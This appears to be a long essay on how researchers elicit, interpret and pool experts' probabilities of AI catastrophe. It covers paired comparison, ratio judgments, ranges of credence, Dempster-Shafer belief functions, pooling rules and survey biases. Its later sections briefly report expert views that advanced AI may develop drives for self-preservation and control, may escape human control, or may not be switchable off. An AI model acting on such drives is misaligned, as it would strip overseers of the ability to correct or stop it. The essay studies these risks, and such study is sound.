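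The results also depend on what respondents believe about the reference events. Suppose AI experts think lightning kills ten times as many people as it does. If an expert considers an AI catastrophe about as likely as death by lightning, researchers who use the true death rate will infer a probability ten times lower than the one the expert has in mind. Seaver and Stillwell considered using causes of death as references for operators' errors, but worried that the judges would have no expertise in causes of death. Researchers can tell respondents the true frequencies, but that makes the comparison a numerical question. A person who knows that one event has a 1 in 100 chance is being asked whether the other event's probability is above 1%.

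### Human error in nuclear power plants

The most thorough test of paired comparison for estimating probabilities was about mistakes by power plant operators. Regulators needed the probabilities of these mistakes for their risk assessments but had few records to calculate them from. Seaver and Stillwell thought paired comparison and a related ranking method could provide the best estimates. A year later, in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) tested paired comparison against asking for probabilities directly.

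Their experts were 19 certified instructors for boiling water reactors, with an average of 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. The instructors had watched many operators respond to simulated accidents. They compared every pair within a set of 15 broad tasks and within a set of 20 more specific ones, 295 pairs in all. They then directly estimated the probability of an error on each of the 35 tasks. The researchers put the comparisons first because hundreds of choices would be harder to remember than a few numbers.

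The two methods' estimates were highly correlated on a logarithmic scale, at 0.94 for the broad tasks and 0.89 for the specific ones. This is good evidence that the instructors had fairly stable beliefs about which errors were more likely and that both methods captured those beliefs, but it isn't evidence about the overall level of risk. Converting scores to probabilities only shifts and stretches the logarithmic scale, which doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlations would have been just as high if the probability of every reference event had been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

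Neither method was clearly more accurate. Nobody knew the true error rates, so Comer and colleagues compared the estimates for the 20 specific tasks with those in a standard handbook. Direct estimates correlated with the handbook's at 0.68, and paired comparisons at 0.57 according to a table in the report, or 0.40 according to its text. But the handbook's figures were themselves mostly expert judgments or extrapolations from loosely related data. In the abstract, Comer and colleagues prefer direct estimation for its ease and the quality of its results, but in the conclusions they call the differences minor.

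The instructors rated their comparisons as more accurate than their direct estimates, giving them 2.1 and 3.1 respectively on a six-point scale where 1 meant accurate. They found the two methods about equally difficult, but comparisons took longer. In half an hour, an expert could make about 100 comparisons, enough for 15 tasks, or directly estimate all 35 probabilities with upper and lower bounds.

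Seaver and Stillwell mention one check against real frequencies. In unpublished work, they used paired comparisons to estimate the chances of dying from various causes, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual rates. This suggests the method can recover much of what people know about familiar risks, but Seaver and Stillwell give no figure for direct estimates of the same causes.

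The nuclear study also showed how much the results depend on the reference events. Comer and colleagues converted the same set of comparisons into probabilities several times, using different references. When they used two reference tasks with probabilities from the instructors' direct estimates, the results tended to fall below the range that the instructors considered plausible. When they used the handbook's probabilities for the same two tasks, the results tended to fall above that range. One task had a very low direct estimate and the other had a high handbook estimate, and with only two references, one extreme value can shift all the other estimates. Using four references greatly reduced this problem. References from simulator experiments had probabilities so close together that the estimates for all the other tasks bunched up too.

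### Ratios and cycles

Researchers can also ask how many times as likely one event is as another. If someone thinks extinction from AI is five times as likely as extinction from an engineered pandemic, and puts the pandemic risk at 0.2%, their probability of extinction from AI is 1%. This method needs only one reference event and doesn't assume a log-linear scale. Seaver and Stillwell thought people judged such ratios better than they estimated small probabilities directly, but not as well as they made simple choices.

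A chain of ratios can link many events with few questions. Four events need only three ratios, each comparing one event with the next. But errors multiply along the chain, as they do in a decomposition, and a mistake in the reference probability changes every estimate by the same factor. Existential risks have no frequency to use as a reference, so a respondent can give consistent ratios between AI, pandemics and nuclear war without saying how likely any of them is.

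The shortest possible chain also leaves no way to detect contradictions, so researchers have to ask at least one extra question to find them. Suppose a forecaster says that extinction from AI is five times as likely as from a pandemic, and that extinction from a pandemic is four times as likely as from nuclear war. She should then say that extinction from AI is 20 times as likely as from nuclear war. If she says eight when asked directly, at least one of her three answers needs to change. She can decide which by comparing her reasons for each. LEAP's figures for AI's share of catastrophic risk don't provide this check, because the researchers didn't ask for the ratio separately.

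Simple choices can also contradict each other. Someone who judges A likelier than B, B likelier than C and C likelier than A has produced an *intransitive cycle*, which no set of probabilities can fit. The usual measure is the *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. The maximum is *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number of events *n*, and *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number. Six events can produce at most eight cycles, so a person whose answers contain five cycles scores 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. Seaver and Stillwell would not discard that person's answers, despite the low score.

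The nuclear instructors scored 0.89 on the broad tasks and 0.86 on the specific ones. With 15 tasks, a score of 0.89 means about 15 cycles out of a possible 140. The instructors agreed less with one another, scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 for comparisons and about 0.4 for direct estimates on a similar scale from 0 to 1.

A low consistency score is a good reason to distrust someone's answers, but a high score is only weak evidence that the answers are right. A person who ranks dangers by how often they appear in the news could compare a hundred pairs without producing a cycle. Cycles may also come from nearly tied pairs, where a contradiction does little harm. A researcher who finds a cycle should check how far apart its events are on the finished scale before concluding that the respondent was guessing.

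### Proposals for existential risk

People who study existential risk are interested in comparisons mainly because very small probabilities are hard to judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that people tend to ignore such probabilities until someone asks about them and then give them too much weight. They propose having forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they could get used to probabilities below 1%, and checking forecasts for logical contradictions, such as rating war in the next three years less likely than war in the first of them. They don't propose paired comparison, but asking forecasters to compare two named dangers might reduce this problem, because the question draws attention to both.

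The Forecasting Research Institute took up the idea after the XPT. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) wrote that they were testing new ways to elicit tiny probabilities. For example, they could give people a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and ask whether their own estimate was higher or lower. They also planned to find out whether top forecasters could judge such probabilities consistently, and whether their answers were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth.

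A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested that respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also wanted researchers to show people what their answers implied. For example, someone who put existential risk from biology at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would be shown that she had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either number.

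No one appears to have published a test of paired comparisons or ratio judgments of existential risk by AI experts. The institute's later surveys of experts, including LEAP, have asked for probabilities directly. It is therefore unknown whether comparisons would give steadier or more accurate p(doom)s than asking for a percentage. The nuclear study is a poor guide because its experts had watched people make the kinds of mistakes they were judging.

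Any test with AI experts would have to account for their deep disagreements. Thurstone's model treats differences between people as random variation around a common average. Suppose half of a panel puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other half puts it at 0.01%. The panel will split evenly on whether the catastrophe is more likely than an event with a 1% probability, so the model will give the two events about the same score, although nobody believes the risk is 1%. Researchers could avoid this by estimating each person's probability separately. With six reference events spaced from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million, three well-chosen comparisons are enough to find which two events a person's estimate falls between, or whether it falls above or below them all.

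The test should also vary the reference events, because the XPT's public survey suggests that a reference event can change the belief it is supposed to measure. One group of experts could compare AI catastrophe with events whose probabilities range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, and another with events from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. If the method works, both groups' answers should imply about the same probability of AI catastrophe. If the implied probability is instead near the middle of each list, the experts are responding to the list.

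To find out whether comparisons improve accuracy, researchers would need questions that will soon have answers, such as whether AI will pass particular tests within a year. They could adapt the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which compared two numerical formats. Its 1,147 participants answered two sets of six questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped, so the researchers could compare each person's answers to the same question in both formats. AI experts could answer questions in the same way, using percentages and comparisons, and researchers could then score both against what happened.

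### What comparison cannot fix

Paired comparison can reduce errors in turning a belief into a number, but it can't supply knowledge that experts lack. If every expert overlooks a way for AI to escape human control, all of them may rank an AI catastrophe below nuclear war. Their answers will contain no cycles and agree completely, but the estimate will be wrong. Better reference events wouldn't help, since the mistake is in the experts' understanding of AI.

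Vague events are a different problem. Seaver and Stillwell thought a full and careful definition of each event was probably the most critical requirement for any kind of expert judgment. This is feasible for a power plant, where a researcher can say which valve the operator has to check, with what instructions and under how much stress. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem for AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They write that engineers can clearly specify how a system might fail in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in general-purpose AI.

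People can often say which of two loosely described errors is more likely, even when they couldn't put a number on either. But loose descriptions can also conceal a misunderstanding. If one expert judges "AI catastrophe" more likely than "nuclear catastrophe" with human extinction in mind, and another makes the same choice thinking of a permanent loss of political control, the researcher will record them as agreeing.

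Forecasters may not use the definition they are given, even when it is precise. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, which would require about 99.99994% of humanity to die. Vasco Grilo, another reader of the institute's plans, guessed that many forecasters had really been estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which he thought much more likely. A forecaster who did that would probably use the same looser definition in every comparison, so her answers would still be perfectly consistent.

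## Reducing uncertainty and disagreement to one number

Even if an expert has a clearly defined event in mind and answers "10%" in every question format, that number doesn't show how much evidence she has or how much a new finding would change her estimate. Researchers lose more information when they combine her answer with others' and publish one figure for the group.

### How firm a probability is

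Scott Alexander's fair coin and his coin of unknown bias both start with a 50% chance of heads, but earlier tosses change the probability only for the coin of unknown bias. If every bias was equally likely at the start, that coin's chance of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses, by Laplace's rule. The table adds a third coin, known only to have landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses.

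| Coin | Chance of heads now | After one more head | After ten more heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 50% | 50.05% | 50.5% |
| Unknown bias, never tossed | 50% | 67% | 92% |

Philosophers call a probability *resilient* if new evidence barely changes it. The probability in the last row is not resilient because of *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which probability is right.

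Two people can have the same p(doom) but differ greatly in how much new evidence could change it. Gita puts the risk at 10% and thinks no research could change her estimate. Hugo thinks there is a 25% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. He puts the risk at 37% if it is and 1% if it isn't. His overall probability is 0.25 × 37% + 0.75 × 1%, which is also 10%.

If Gita and Hugo had to decide today, both should reject the $10 trillion pause in the earlier example, which was worth its cost only if the risk was above 20%. But Hugo has a reason to pay for research first. If a study could tell him how hard AI is to control, there is a 25% chance that he would learn the risk is 37%. The pause would then have an expected benefit of $18.5 trillion, or $8.5 trillion after costs. So the study is worth up to about $2.1 trillion to Hugo (a quarter of $8.5 trillion) and nothing to Gita, at least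 for this decision. Bates had a similar reason for preferring a simulated range of risks to a single average.

### Ranges of credence

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, no single number is justified. They represent a person's belief by a range, or *imprecise credence*, which contains every probability the person thinks the evidence allows. For a coin of unknown bias, the range might run all the way from 0% to 100%, whereas for a coin known to be fair it is just 50%. Leike's p(doom) of 10–90% can be read as an imprecise credence.

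The main argument for ranges is that a precise number implies more knowledge than the person has. A range also avoids an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the possibilities. In the cube factory example, someone who sees no reason to start from lengths, areas or volumes can report the range from 1/8 to 1/2.

The main objection to using ranges is that they can leave it unclear how to act. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga made this point with a pair of bets. Suppose someone's credence that governments will sign a treaty on AI by 2030 ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet pays her $15 if they sign and costs her $10 if they don't. The second pays her $15 if they don't sign and costs her $10 if they do. Taking both guarantees her a $5 profit.

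The first bet is favourable if the probability of a treaty is above 40%, and the second if it is below 60%. Anyone with a single credence will therefore find at least one of them favourable. But her range includes probabilities below 40%, where the first bet is bad, and above 60%, where the second is bad. If she is free to refuse any bet that isn't favourable across her whole range, she can refuse both and miss the $5 she was guaranteed to gain by taking both. Defenders of ranges reply that she should consider the two bets together, which works if she knows that the second will be offered.

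A government with a range of 1–30% for AI catastrophe would face a similar problem with the pause. It would pause if it needed only one probability in the range to justify pausing, but not if it needed all of them to. It could also use the midpoint, 15.5%, but that would reduce the range to a single number again. The range may reflect the evidence accurately, but the government would still have to choose a rule for acting on it.

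A very wide range can also prevent someone from learning from evidence. Suppose her range includes every probability between 0% and 100%, and she finds evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1,000. Her range will still run from 0% to 100%, because it included starting probabilities so low that even this evidence leaves them near zero. To learn from the evidence, she would have to rule out some extreme views in advance, which requires the kind of judgement that the range was supposed to avoid.

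### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn proposes a different way to show how little an expert knows. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He separates randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He argues that probability handles randomness well, but that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

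His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. Lohn asks three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One side in six definitely has one, so the *belief* is 1/6, or 17%.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Two sides are definitely blank and the other four could have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6, or 67%.
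- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate of the *probability* is 1/3, or 33%.

The terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn proposes that an AI expert divide 100% into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, *C*, *N* and *I* are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

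He applies this to the 25% that the concerned group gave in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The group's members might have meant several different things by that number.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
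| 25% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant, while one in the second row claims to know almost nothing. In the third row, the expert says "probability" but means belief. (Lohn offers this as another reading of 25%, although his formula turns it into 100%.)

The same method shows that people with very different p(doom)s could agree about the evidence *for* catastrophe. Lohn supposes that sceptics and concerned experts both have a belief of 0.05% in catastrophe. If the sceptics are 49.95% certain of no catastrophe, their probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. If the concerned experts are only 0.15% certain of no catastrophe, theirs is 25%. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think this happened in 2023, because the two groups' written reasons suggest that they also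 disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

The formula for probability is a weak point of the proposal because it ignores ignorance. The expert in the second row gets 25% because a quarter of the little she claims to know points to catastrophe. Dividing her ignorance equally between catastrophe and survival would give her 49.9%. The same approach would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42%. For someone who knows almost nothing, the same three numbers can therefore produce very different probabilities depending on how the formula treats ignorance, so it is hard to infer her view from a stated 25%.

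### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine experts' answers. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each is otherwise certain that there will be none. To apply *Dempster's rule*, an analyst multiplies their answers for each combination:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

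The rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and scales up the remaining 0.71 to 1. The combined belief in catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, much lower than either expert's figure.

This looks odd, but it would make sense if each expert had started at 50% and then independently found evidence against catastrophe. Their combined evidence should be stronger than either expert's alone. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying their odds, 15/85 and 20/80, gives the same 4.2%. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If both had started at 5%, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and combining that evidence would raise the probability to about 46%.

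The result also depends on what the analyst does with the 85% and 80% that the experts didn't assign to catastrophe. The next table gives belief first and plausibility second. *Yager's rule* treats contradictions as ignorance instead of discarding them.

| How the analyst treats the experts' answers | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
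| The remainder is ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. An analyst with only the experts' percentages would have to guess which row applied. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as what probability they assign.

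Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that getting such different results from different rules is an important shortcoming. Some results are paradoxical. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives 1% to a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour becomes certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Lohn also accepts that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. He aims to communicate uncertainty better and doesn't promise more accurate forecasts.

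Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, made a more basic criticism in a 1990 article. He argued that if people represent partial knowledge with such numbers and update them by the theory's rules, the results can't be a basis for rational decisions. Lohn quotes a more favourable passage from the article, in which Pearl grants that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl added that the available ways of combining evidence couldn't use this richness.

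The second row of the table of triplets illustrates Pearl's worry about decisions. A government told that catastrophe has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% can't tell whether a pause is worth $10 trillion. Lohn notes that high plausibilities might motivate more aggressive action, although they may reflect only how little anyone knows. His questions about the evidence for and against seem useful even without the arithmetic, since an expert can answer that they have almost none either way, which the government couldn't learn from an estimate of 25%.

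### Pooling a group's answers

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. Dempster's rule is a poor way to pool p(doom)s because it assumes the experts have independent evidence, and AI researchers mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments. Suppose five of them give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, and each assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule then gives a pooled probability of about one in 1.9 million, even though one of the five thinks catastrophe is likely.

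For experts who have seen the same evidence, three simpler rules are common:

- The mean is the total divided by five, or 21.2%.
- The median is the middle answer, or 5%.
- The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the five people's odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 5.3%. (Lohn recommends an extended form of this method, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who disagree about the same evidence.)

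The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 80% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The highest answer rises to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| The middle answer rises to 15% | 23.2% | 15% | 6.6% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the five estimates is right but has no idea which. For that reader, there is a one in five chance that the risk is 80%, which contributes 16 of the mean's 21.2 percentage points. The mean barely changes if the lowest estimate is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, which is reasonable for someone making a decision, because both are close to zero.

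The median is the middle answer, with as many answers above it as below it, so one careless or mischievous answer can't distort it much. But it would be the same if the two most worried experts said 6% and 7% instead of 20% and 80%, and that difference should matter to a government.

The geometric mean of odds treats a tenfold difference in odds as equally important anywhere on the scale, so a very low answer can cancel a very high one. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the pooled result is 0% whatever the others answer. Some of the XPT's forecasts of extinction were exactly 0%, so a researcher using this method has to replace each zero with a small number, and the result depends on which number she chooses.

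Pooling odds with the geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same result whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose all five experts learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If each updates separately, the pooled probability rises from 5.3% to about 36%. Updating the pooled 5.3% directly gives the same 36%. When probabilities are simply averaged, the order matters. The average of the five updated answers is 43%, but updating the original average of 21.2% gives 73%.

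The mean is inconsistent because it gives everyone equal weight after the finding, as if the finding were no evidence about who was right. The finding was more likely on the view of the expert at 80% than on any other expert's view, so someone who was unsure which expert to trust should now trust her more. Her share of the weight should rise from 20% to 56%. With the new weights, the mean is 73% instead of 43%.

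Records of past forecasts can help choose between rules for combining probabilities on ordinary questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that they could forecast geopolitical events well by pooling forecasters' odds and then moving the result further from 50%. Each forecaster knows something the others don't, so the group should be more confident than its typical member. Squaring the five AI experts' pooled odds, for example, would lower the probability from 5.3% to 0.3%. This adjustment would be hard to justify for AI catastrophe, because the experts share most of their information and nobody can check whether it improves accuracy.

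The choice between the rules can determine what a government does, even though none of them can show which expert is right. The pause is narrowly justified at 21.2% but clearly not at 5%.

### Who answered

The choice of experts can matter even more than the choice of rule. The next table brings together four groups' answers.

| Who answered | What they estimated | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
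| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Up to 89 | 0.38% | – |
| Experts in the XPT, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Up to 80 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

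The highest median is 66 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from the questions covering different events, since the 2026 question covered disempowerment and didn't require AI to be the cause. One of the 59 respondents put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought most of the risk came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

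The 59 leaders were also a highly selected group. They attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose that career. One commentator estimated that the people invited represent only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and that many share a similar outlook. Even so, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

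In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. A newspaper could truthfully report either the median or the mean, and readers would get very different impressions.

Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists by a single p(doom) figure would also hide the mix of hopes and fears within each person. On the survey's question about five long-run outcomes, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

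### People who didn't answer

The AI Impacts team wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and only 15% took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. Suppose half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and such researchers were twice as likely to respond as others. Then only a third of all the researchers contacted would give 5% or more, so their median would be below 5%.

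In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that such a large bias is unlikely. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team offered payment and sent many reminders, so that taking part wouldn't depend only on interest in the subject. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

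Her best evidence is still the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

If AI safety enthusiasts were over-represented among respondents, they could affect the mean more than the median. Suppose a tenth of the respondents were enthusiasts whose answers averaged 60%, but enthusiasts made up only a twentieth of the field. Correcting for this would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 13.8% and barely change the median.

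Other differences between respondents and non-respondents are small or go in the opposite direction. Women responded at about two-thirds the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

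Grace's checks can't rule out every kind of bias. A researcher who considers long-range forecasting worthless might ignore an invitation to a survey on the future of AI progress without knowing that the survey would mention extinction. Some such researchers would presumably give low probabilities if they took part, and others would refuse to give any. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether that changes the results.

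### Asking researchers for something else

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the AI Impacts survey framed its question about extinction. It also reports the view that speculation about the distant future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

One alternative is to let researchers name their own concerns. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that AI researchers generally aren't concerned about an existential threat. That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still mention misinformation first, because it is happening now. An open question shows what is already on researchers'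 minds, which may not include a danger they would consider if asked for its probability.

Surveys can also ask about policy instead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Nobody can convert that result into a p(doom). A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% might support a slowdown because she thinks it would have few downsides, and one who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

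### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked about the beliefs behind probabilities of AI catastrophe, but not for the probabilities themselves. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

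Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

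| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
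| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Many people didn't fit neatly into either of these clusters of beliefs. If the percentages describe the same respondents, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that the risks are overstated. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could consistently hold both views, because 1% is enough to worry about and far below Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

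Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew at least fairly well what *instrumental convergence* is, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

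But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the survey's ten or so safety researchers would know the terms and be worried in any case. Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people.

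Field's own experiment doesn't support the explanation either. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but opinions barely moved and Field couldn't distinguish the effects from chance. But a short passage may be too little to make a difference, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, because the typical one spent 80 hours on the project and still put the risk near 0.1%.

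If experts fall into two camps, a pooled p(doom) may describe neither. If half of a field puts the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 30%, the mean is about 15% and the geometric mean of odds is about 2%. The median could jump from 0.1% to 30% if a few people changed camps or a few more from one camp answered the survey. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the full distribution of answers, along with each respondent's views on questions such as whether people can always turn AI off.
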